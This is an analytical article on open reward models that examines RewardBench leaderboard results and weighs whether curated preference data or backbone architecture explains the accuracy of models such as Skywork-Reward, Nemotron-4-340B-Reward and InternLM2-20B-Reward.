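# Curated preference data or model architecture: what leaderboards show about the accuracy of open reward models

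## How open reward models are trained and ranked

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in the later stages of building a chatbot. A language model that has only had its initial training on large amounts of text can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions the way users want, and nobody has a formula for what users want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest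 score.

Many reward models are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. They have usually been compared on RewardBench, a test set and public leaderboard launched in March 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. In October 2024, a model with 27 billion parameters ranked first after training on only about 80,000 pairs of answers. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on nearly the same pairs, then overtook it. The small dataset suggests that careful data selection is what counts, while the larger model's success points to size or design. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how reward models are built and what a leaderboard score measures.

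### From language model to reward model

Open reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the 27-billion-parameter model, gives two examples from the safety part of its data. For the prompt "How to make a bomb?", the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a detailed procedure. For "How to make a cake?", the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. Human annotators assign the labels or, as in much of the Skywork dataset, another model does. Some datasets also record how much better the chosen answer is.

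Training starts from an existing language model, called the backbone. A language model's final layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers usually replace this layer with a linear layer that has a single output, called the head (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). The head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, usually the state at the last token of the answer. It has a few thousand weights, while the backbone has billions, so nearly all the processing of the answer happens in the backbone.

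Liu and colleagues started with two existing chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, and added a scoring head with random initial weights to each. The scores are meaningless until the model is trained on the preference pairs.

The same leaderboard also ranks models that judge answers in other ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chatbot's implicit score for an answer is based on how much more probable it makes that answer than it did before DPO training. Generative reward models write their judgement as text.

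### The Bradley-Terry model and loss

The standard training objective goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let c be the score of the chosen answer and r the score of the rejected one. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is then

P = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − c))

and the loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

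L = −log P = log(1 + exp(r − c))

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss L over all pairs. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and P is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. If they were equal, P would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

Each pair corrects the model's scores with a strength of 1 − P. This is 0.18 for the correctly ordered pair above and 0.82 for the wrongly ordered one, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But if an annotator has swapped the labels on a pair that the model orders correctly, that pair produces a large correction in the wrong direction.

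The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so raw scores from different reward models cannot be compared. The loss also depends on the size of the gap, whereas benchmark accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Doubling both scores in the example raises P to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05 but does not change the accuracy.

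### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 test pairs in four categories. A reward model scores the two answers to a prompt separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random scoring would win half the pairs, on average.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chatbot, or with a high rating | From a weaker chatbot, or with a lower rating |
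| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Slightly worse, or plausible but off the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words | Complies with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a correct mathematical solution | Code with a bug or a wrong solution |

The Chat category tests basic competence. In its easiest part, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The code pairs in the Reasoning category cover six programming languages, and the two answers in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens.

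Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a test set that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023 to catch out language models acting as judges. LLMBar supplies 100 ordinary comparisons and 319 adversarial ones, of four kinds:

- Neighbor (134 pairs): the rejected answer responds to a different but closely related instruction.
- GPTInst (92 pairs): GPT-4 writes an instruction similar to the original, and the rejected answer responds to that one.
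- GPTOut (47 pairs): GPT-4 answers the right prompt, under orders to be unhelpful.
- Manual (46 pairs): people constructed the trick pairs by hand.

The wrong answer in these pairs can look better than the right one. In GPTInst, the rejected answers average about 1,620 characters and the chosen ones about 735, so a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers will do worse than chance. Starling-RM-34B topped the list of best models in Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the post that announced the benchmark. Lambert and colleagues report that it scores 96.9% on Chat but only 31.3% on Neighbor and 39.1% on GPTInst.

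The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four category accuracies. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair has the same weight. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs get extra weight so that mathematics and code each count for half. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an early leader, scored 96.9 in Chat, 76.8 in Chat Hard, 92.2 in Safety and 97.3 in Reasoning, which gives an overall score of 90.8.

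The RewardBench paper lists the same model at 89.0 because the original formula included a fifth category, Prior Sets, at half weight. Prior Sets consists of older preference test sets, on which accuracies are low. In *Separate Scores*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's page, Haoxiang-Wang objected that lacking a Prior Sets result gave models an advantage. The maintainer replied that the leaderboard now left the category out by default. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which formula each paper used.

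Equal weighting of categories makes some pairs count much more than others. A Chat Hard pair is worth about 0.055 points of the final score, and a code pair about 0.013. The 319 adversarial pairs make up 11% of the test set but 17.5% of the score. They matter even more because top models have little room to improve on Chat. Eighteen of the top twenty open models in the 2024 paper scored above 91% on Chat, while Chat Hard scores across the twenty ranged from 47% to 77%.

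### RewardBench 2 and the other benchmarks

Within a year the best entries on RewardBench were at about 95%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out to build a harder test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which lowers the risk that a reward model has met them in training. Each prompt outside one special domain comes with four answers, of which one is correct, and the reward model must give that one the highest score. Random scoring succeeds 25% of the time. The six domains, with examples from the paper, are:

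- Factuality (475 prompts): picking the accurate answer. On the differences between Test and one-day cricket, the rejected answers contain errors deep in the text, such as invented scoring rules.
- Precise Instruction Following (160): obeying an exact constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence.
- Math (183): problems from school to college level. One concerns the type of a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°.
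- Safety (450): complying or refusing as appropriate. For a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the refusal is the correct answer.
- Focus (495): staying on the question. The prompt concerns the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected answers discuss matters such as its environmental effects.
- Ties (102): prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

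Ties has its own scoring rule, based on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. If "red" and "green" are both correct, a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" and a wrong answer just below "green" would meet the first condition but fail the second. The final score is the unweighted mean over the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus.

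Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop would follow from the format alone, because a model must score the correct answer above three others instead of one. A reward model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. They are not quite independent, since all three comparisons involve the same correct answer, but a 75 on RewardBench 2 is still a much stronger result than a 75 on RewardBench.

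Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested reward models on both versions and on five other benchmarks:

- PPE Preference: agreement with human votes from the Chatbot Arena website, where LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* counts 16,038 comparisons between answers from 20 models.
- PPE Correctness: telling right from wrong answers to five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.
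- RMB: real users' prompts with a language model's verdicts as the standard, partly in a best-of-N format.
- RM-Bench: resistance to changes of style and length, and sensitivity to small changes of content.
- JudgeBench: pairs of answers to difficult problems, for example from the coding test LiveCodeBench.

The seven-benchmark average is the mean score over all seven benchmarks. The six-benchmark average leaves out the original RewardBench, which helps check whether a gain on RewardBench extends beyond it. Both averages mix two kinds of measurement. PPE Preference and RMB measure agreement with a human or machine judge, while most of the others measure whether the model identified the objectively correct answer.

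### The parts of a recipe

Asking whether data or architecture matters more is too coarse for reward models, because each term covers several decisions. Architecture means the backbone and the head. Developers choose the backbone's family (such as Llama or Gemma), its size, and its stage of post-training (for example, a raw pretrained model or a finished chat assistant). For the data, they choose the sources and whether to curate the preference pairs by selecting, filtering or relabelling them before training.

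A training recipe also includes choices that concern neither the preference data nor the model architecture. The loss may be the Bradley-Terry loss or a variant such as the scaled version, which weights each pair by how much better the chosen answer is. Developers may also combine trained models, either by averaging the parameters of two (weight averaging) or by running several and aggregating their scores (score ensembling). The recipe also includes ordinary training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

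A leaderboard compares whole training recipes. Liu and colleagues (2025) report a RewardBench score of 95.1 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the larger model from the opening example, and 94.3 for the second release of the 27-billion-parameter model. The two models differ in backbone family, backbone size and loss, among other things, so the 0.8-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

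To attribute a reward model's accuracy to one factor, such as its data or backbone, researchers have to change only that factor and retrain the model. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of data by training the same two backbones on three datasets, and the effect of the loss by training one backbone on the same preference pairs with eight losses. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models in a common setup, varying the backbone, data and training settings. These experiments are stronger evidence of what makes a reward model accurate than leaderboard entries.

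It is hard to change only one variable at a time when comparing reward models. Replacing Llama 8B with Gemma 27B changes both model family and size, whereas replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B changes almost nothing but size. A larger dataset also means more training if the number of passes stays the same. With 128 pairs per update, two passes over 80,000 pairs make 1,250 updates, and two passes over 700,000 make almost 11,000. An experimenter can hold either the number of passes or the number of updates fixed, but not both.

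The result of a comparison also depends on what was held fixed. For example, a loss designed to cope with mislabelled pairs may help on a noisy dataset and do nothing on a clean one. Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if the gap is within sampling error or the training data contains test prompts.

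## Small curated datasets against larger mixtures

The 27-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in October 2024 came from an experiment comparing training datasets. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma backbone on each of three datasets. The first, Preference 700K, is a mixture of about 700,000 pairs assembled by another group. The second pooled about 378,000 pairs from seven public sources, and the third, Skywork 80K, is a selection of 81,973 pairs from that pool. All six models had a single-output linear head and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

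With both backbones, accuracy rose as the dataset shrank. Most of the gain appeared when Liu and colleagues replaced one set of sources with another, and only a small part when they discarded pairs. Their scores therefore support a narrower claim than their heading, "Quality over quantity".

### From 378,000 pairs to 82,000

The seven sources differ a great deal in size and in who labelled them.

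| Source | Answers written by | Labels from | Pairs available | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People and six language models | People | about 10,000 | 7,221 |
| OffsetBias | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 8,504 | 8,504 |
| WildGuardMix | Eight language models | People | about 87,000 | 6,709 |
| Magpie Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM | about 50,000 | 27,785 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM | about 98,000 | 29,682 |
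| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM | about 98,000 | 2,030 |
| Magpie Air | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | about 98,000 | 42 |

The four Magpie sets are wholly synthetic. A chat model receives only the opening marker of a user's message, generates a question to follow it, and then writes five answers. ArmoRM, the early RewardBench leader, scores all five. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

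Magpie made up about 93% of the pool, and Liu and colleagues feared that it would drown out the other sources. They cut it down in three steps:

1. They gave each pair a score, the mean of ArmoRM's scores for its chosen and rejected answers. A pair therefore ranks high when both answers are good, even if the two are close in quality.
2. They subtracted 0.1 from the score of every Air pair and 0.05 from every Pro (Llama 3) pair. ArmoRM had often rated answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter ones. Liu and colleagues took this for a bias in ArmoRM and set the offsets by hand so that the ranking favoured stronger models.
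3. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs, and the top 10% of everything else combined.

The offsets look tiny, but they removed nearly all of two sets, leaving only 42 of about 98,000 Air pairs. The percentages in the last step also changed the mix of subjects. Of the 59,539 Magpie pairs that remained, 29,657 are mathematics and 8,193 are coding. Dividing these counts by the selection rates suggests that the last step raised the share of mathematics in Magpie from about 29% to 50%. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their scoring rule is optimal, and they did not look for better offsets.

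Liu and colleagues filtered WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, differently. Most of its prompts, harmful or harmless, come with several refusals and several compliant answers, which they paired up as in the bomb and cake examples. An early version of their reward model, trained on the other sources, already ordered most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped the ordinary pairs and kept the adversarial ones, in which the prompt disguises what the user wants. On an internal validation set, training on all the adversarial pairs lowered general accuracy more than it improved safety, so they kept only those that the early version had ordered correctly. This rule removes both mislabelled and difficult pairs, and the paper does not report how many of each it removed.

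For HelpSteer2 they kept only the pairs in which one answer had a higher helpfulness rating than the other. OffsetBias went in whole.

The selection changed the proportions of the dataset as well as its size. Magpie's share fell from about 93% to 73%, while OffsetBias rose from about 2% to 10% and HelpSteer2 from about 2% to 9%, although neither gained any pairs. The role of the safety filter in the comparison is less clear. If Magpie was 93% of a 378,000-pair pool, the other three sources had about 26,000 pairs between them, so the pool cannot have included most of the 87,000 WildGuardMix examples. Much of the safety filtering had probably happened before the pool was complete, which would make the step from 378,000 to 82,000 pairs mainly a test of the Magpie selection.

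### What Preference 700K contains

The large mixture comes from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a recipe for open RLHF training. Liu and colleagues list eight sources for it, including HH-RLHF (human choices between answers from an early Anthropic model), SHP (Reddit comments ranked by users' votes), UltraFeedback (answers from many models, rated by GPT-4) and UltraInteract (reasoning problems). Dong and colleagues, however, list ten sources with about 849,000 pairs, of which those eight account for about 796,000.

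Dong and colleagues curated this mixture by removing about 10% of the data, including conversations with incorrect labels and pairs whose two answers had nearly equal ratings.

Counting pairs also overstates how much larger Preference 700K is than the 378,000-pair pool. UltraFeedback contributes 340,025 pairs but only 63,591 prompts, because each prompt has four answers that can be paired in up to six ways. The eight sources together contain about 323,000 prompts. Magpie has one pair per prompt, so the 378,000-pair pool covers roughly as many different prompts as Preference 700K. The two differ mostly in the age of the answers, the labellers, and the kind of mistake that gets an answer rejected.

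### The six reward models compared

Liu and colleagues report these RewardBench scores:

| Backbone | Dataset | Mean | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference 700K | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 378K pool | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork 80K | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Preference 700K | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
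| Gemma-2-27B | 378K pool | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Skywork 80K | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of each change of data:

| Change of dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K to Skywork 80K | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| of which Preference 700K to 378K pool | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| of which 378K pool to Skywork 80K | +0.7 | +1.2 |

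Only the last row isolates the effect of curation, meaning the selection of pairs, because both of its datasets draw on the same sources. That selection accounts for about an eighth of the total gain with Llama and a fifth with Gemma. The rest came from switching to different sources, which changed the prompts, answers and labels all at once.

Replacing Llama 8B with Gemma 27B added 1.2 points when the models were trained on Preference 700K, 0.8 on the pool and 1.3 on Skywork 80K. The larger backbone, which also belongs to a different family, raised the score about as much as the selection did, and both raised it far less than the change of sources. Llama 8B trained on the unfiltered pool scored 3.7 points above Gemma 27B trained on Preference 700K.

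The selection effect is small when counted in test pairs. With Llama, training on Skywork 80K rather than the pool led the model to rank about 13 more pairs correctly in Chat Hard and about 4 more in Chat, but about 7 fewer in Safety. Reasoning scores fell slightly with both backbones, even though the selection had favoured mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues give one score per combination, with no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much a different random start would have changed these numbers. Both backbones improved overall, but this is weak evidence that discarding 296,000 pairs raised accuracy. There is better evidence that it did no overall harm, which is useful to anyone paying for the training.

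### Whether the models had equal amounts of training

Liu and colleagues write that they trained on the 378,000-pair pool for two passes to match the number of updates in the other runs. Readers can partly check this against the paper's settings.

On Skywork 80K they made two passes with 128 pairs per update, or about 1,280 updates. On Preference 700K they followed Dong and colleagues in making a single pass with 512 pairs per update, or about 1,370 updates, which is close to the Skywork count. For the pool, the paper gives the number of passes but not the number of pairs per update. With 512 pairs, two passes would make about 1,480 updates, and the claim of similar update counts would hold. With 128 pairs, they would make about 5,900, more than four times as many as on Skywork 80K.

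The comparison with Preference 700K is therefore reasonably fair. The model trained on the small dataset processed about 164,000 pairs, counting repeats, against 700,000, so extra training does not explain its better result. The comparison with the pool is less certain. If the smaller batch size applied there, longer training on synthetic pairs could partly explain why the pool came out slightly behind.

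### Where the gain over Preference 700K comes from

Almost all of Skywork 80K's advantage over Preference 700K comes from Chat Hard, where the score rises by 20.0 points with Llama (67.3 to 87.3) and by 19.7 with Gemma (71.7 to 91.4). Because Chat Hard counts for a quarter of the final score, it contributes 5.0 of Llama's 5.6-point gain and 4.9 of Gemma's 5.7 (90% and 87%). Scores rise slightly on Reasoning and Safety and fall on Chat. Averaged over these three categories, the advantage is 0.7 points with Llama and 1.0 with Gemma.

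ArmoRM labelled 73% of the pairs in Skywork 80K, yet it scores only 76.8 on Chat Hard, far below both Skywork models trained on that data. It scores higher than both on Chat, Safety and Reasoning. The Skywork models are therefore very unlikely to have learned their strength on Chat Hard from ArmoRM's labels. The more likely source is the other 27% of the pairs, particularly those from OffsetBias.

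### The OffsetBias pairs

Models that judge answers tend to prefer a polished answer over a plain one, even when the polished one is wrong. To correct this, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, used two methods to build pairs in which the better-looking answer is the rejected one.

- Off-topic answers (3,062 pairs): GPT-4 rewrites an instruction into a similar but different one and answers the new version. That answer is rejected. The chosen answer addresses the original instruction and comes from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, or from an existing dataset.
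- Erroneous answers (5,442 pairs): GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. In the example that they gave the models, a fluent description of the kookaburra calls it native to Korea.

They then discarded every pair that two test models both judged correctly, leaving only hard cases. The WildGuardMix filter did the reverse, keeping the pairs that a model already judged correctly.

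The off-topic method adapts GPTInst, one of the procedures used to build Chat Hard. About half of that category consists of GPTInst pairs and the similar Neighbor pairs, so that half tests the same pattern that reward models learn from the off-topic training pairs.

Park and colleagues also ran something close to the missing experiment. They took FsfairX, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained on their full mixture, and added OffsetBias to it. The changes in its RewardBench scores look very much like those that Liu and colleagues obtained by replacing the whole dataset:

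| Category | Preference 700K to Skywork 80K, Llama-3.1-8B | FsfairX before and after OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Chat Hard | +20.0 | +15.6 |
| Safety | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| Mean of the four | +5.6 | +4.7 |

The exact matches in two rows are surely luck, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. Adding 8,504 pairs to a model built on the large mixture reproduced about three quarters of the gain on Chat Hard. This estimate is rough, partly because the backbones are different versions of Llama. Also, Park and colleagues trained an intermediate model on OffsetBias plus a subset of the original data and then merged its weights with those of FsfairX, and the merging itself may have affected the result.

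The OffsetBias paper has a cleaner test, using a generative judge, a Llama-3-8B model that outputs which of two answers is better. The researchers trained it on 268,000 ordinary preference pairs plus the OffsetBias dataset, then repeated the training with one type of OffsetBias pair left out at a time.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all of OffsetBias | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
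| Without the off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Without the erroneous pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

LLMBar is the main source of Chat Hard. HHH Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench tests agreement with verdicts on chatbot conversations. The 3,062 off-topic pairs raised the LLMBar score by 14 points but barely changed the other two. The erroneous pairs helped less on LLMBar but improved all three scores. So part of what a model learns from OffsetBias is general, while another part is closely fitted to one style of test question. These results come from a generative judge rather than a reward model with a scoring head, but the data are the same, and there is no obvious reason why their effect should be so narrow in one and broad in the other.

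Making a reward model resist one cue can also introduce new errors. On a small test of specific biases, FsfairX improved from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 cases where the wrong answer was much longer. It fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 where the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, instead of following the instruction. Park and colleagues warn that their pairs may introduce the opposite bias and recommend using them only to supplement other data. The drop in Chat fits this warning, since the better answers in that category usually come from the stronger chatbot and tend to look like good answers.

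Liu and colleagues do not report how Skywork 80K performs without OffsetBias. The pool already contained all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, which could help explain why most of the gain on Chat Hard came before any selection among the Magpie pairs. The further gain from the pool to Skywork 80K may be partly due to better Magpie pairs or to the larger share of OffsetBias in the mix.

### HelpSteer2 and the value of careful ratings

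Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, reached 80.3 on Chat Hard with a dataset that contains no adversarial pairs, so a high score is possible without them. The HelpSteer2 dataset also supplies 9% of Skywork 80K.

More than 95% of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed non-English prompts and prompts with code because their annotators could not judge them. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics for variety and gave extra weight to the most complex requests. Each prompt has two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA models of several sizes and generations.

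At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer, and the dataset keeps the three ratings that agree best. If the remaining ratings of either answer still differed by more than two points, the prompt was dropped. Filtering removed about half of all annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

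Curation improved the agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after they had clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after the final filter. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is also lower, at 0.06 in HelpSteer2 compared with 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset. A reward model trained on these ratings is less likely to learn to favour long answers, which should help on Chat Hard.

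To test the dataset, Wang and colleagues trained the same backbone, the pretrained Llama 3 70B, on four datasets separately.

| Training data | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 |

The most informative comparison is between the two HelpSteer versions, which use the same five ratings. Training on the newer version gives a score 22.7 points higher. That version has more annotators per answer, answers from stronger and more varied models, and prompts from ordinary conversations instead of business tasks such as summarising a document. The comparison shows that these changes together make a large difference, but not which of them are responsible.

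HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, the two weakest datasets in this test, together contribute about 150,000 pairs to Preference 700K. The large mixture lacked two sources that raise Chat Hard scores and contained two that do little for them, for reasons largely unrelated to its size.

### Ten thousand pairs against 2.4 million

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the strongest example of a small dataset used with a very large base model, was also trained on HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this model, which has a pretrained backbone of 340 billion parameters and topped RewardBench in June 2024. InternLM2-20B-Reward, whose training Cai, Cao and colleagues describe in *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), used a much larger mixture of up to 2.4 million pairs, some with human labels and some synthetic. Liu and colleagues list both models in their comparison.

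| | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 10,000 pairs with human ratings | Up to 2.4 million pairs |
| Languages of the data | English | English and Chinese |
| Backbone | 340B, pretrained only | 20B, already trained to follow instructions |
| Head | Five outputs, one per rating | One output |
| Training target | The ratings themselves | The order of the two answers |
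| Chat | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| Chat Hard | 87.1 | 76.5 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 89.9 |
| Reasoning | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| Mean | 92.2 | 90.2 |

The developers' own figures are slightly lower. NVIDIA reports 92.0 for its model, and InternLM's model card lists 89.5 for the other.

The models differ in nearly everything besides their data too, so their scores don't by themselves show that 10,000 good pairs beat 2.4 million ordinary ones. Nemotron's backbone is 17 times as large. Its head predicts the five ratings, and a weighted sum turns them into one score. Wang and colleagues believe this method explains part of the result, because the ratings carry more information than a bare preference and because a separate output for verbosity helps the model tell length from quality. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they chose the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected answers on RewardBench's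 prompts. If the published scores rely on those weights, the scores are somewhat too high.

Cai and colleagues trained InternLM2-20B-Reward with a different instruction in front of the conversation for each domain, so that one model could learn conflicting preferences, such as being helpful and being harmless. The RewardBench test on the model card leaves these instructions out. The training loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, and a penalty keeps the scores between −5 and 5.

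Nemotron's lead again depends on Chat Hard. Without that category, InternLM2-20B-Reward would lead by 1.0 point despite its much smaller backbone. InternLM's model also has the higher overall score when the backbones are closer in size. Wang and colleagues reached 88.8 with HelpSteer2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while InternLM reports 89.5 for its 20-billion-parameter model. InternLM's smaller models, which it presents as trained on the same 2.4 million pairs, score 86.6 with 7 billion parameters and 80.6 with 1.8 billion. Given such large differences between backbones, the backbone alone could easily account for the two-point gap between Nemotron and InternLM2-20B-Reward.

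## Curation applied to millions of pairs

Skywork 80K was both small and carefully selected, so we can't tell from its results alone which of the two mattered. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues kept the careful selection but used far more data. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, which they named SynPref-40M, kept 26 million of them, and trained a new series of reward models on those.

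One of the new models has the same backbone as the smaller Skywork model of 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same kind of head and the same loss. It averages 85.8 across seven benchmarks, against 69.1 for the v0.2 release of the older model. The README file for the new series lists a higher RM-Bench score for the older model, which raises its average to 70.2, but the gain still exceeds 15 points. The training settings changed too, including a much larger batch, but Liu and colleagues say the larger batch shortened training without affecting the final accuracy, which leaves the data as the main explanation for the gain.

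### How the pipeline labels and filters pairs

The pool comes from more than 40 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both. Nearly three quarters of the prompts are requests for information or for help with code. Before each round of curation, Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

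Stage 1 builds up about a million pairs over eight rounds, starting from Skywork 80K. Language models first describe each pair: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, which qualities the user wants, and how to judge this particular case. Human annotators then check the descriptions of a subset and decide which answer is better. They may consult search engines and chatbots, but the final verdict has to be their own. Liu and colleagues call these human-verified labels gold, and labels from language models silver. Each round has three steps:

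1. They train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones. For each gold pair they record p, the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the human's choice.
2. They search the unlabelled pool for pairs that resemble the ones the model finds hard. A gold pair that the model gets wrong (p of 0.5 or less) brings in the eight most similar pairs. Otherwise the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.7 brings in three pairs and a p of 0.95 only one.
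3. A group of strong language models labels the new pairs. The instructions include up to eight similar gold pairs, with the human verdicts, as examples. Each model judges a pair several times, and the votes are then pooled within and across models.

Stage 2 handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. It uses two reward models, the best one from Stage 1 and another trained only on gold labels. A pair keeps its existing label if the best model agrees with it; otherwise, the language models judge the pair again, with gold examples as before. A pair is kept only if its label also matches the gold-trained model's preference.

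Curation removed about 14 million pairs. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental variant of the 8-billion-parameter model with discarded pairs added back, swapping the chosen and rejected answers, and the average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They advise against using this variant in products because they have not examined the swapped pairs closely.

In a random sample of the filter's decisions, human reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it swapped. When two Skywork reward models from 2024 did the filtering together, reviewers agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the swapped ones. Even with the better filter, a human reviewer would dispute about one in seven of the kept labels.

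Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the final 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at 10 to 70 cents per label.

### Public datasets under one training recipe

To find out what the public data is worth without this treatment, Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and one more on all of them combined. These are some of the results:

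| Training data | Seven-benchmark average | RewardBench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's mixture for OLMo 2 1B | 69.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
| Preference 700K | 68.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Infinity-Preference | 67.3 | 88.1 | 62.8 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 83.7 | 61.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 63.0 | 80.2 | 54.9 |
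| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| OffsetBias | 57.9 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| Magpie Ultra | 55.5 | 68.1 | 57.6 |

Combining everything gave no advantage over the best single mixture. The half-point difference is too small to show that combining did harm, because each score comes from one run and the top twelve entries are within 1.3 points of each other.

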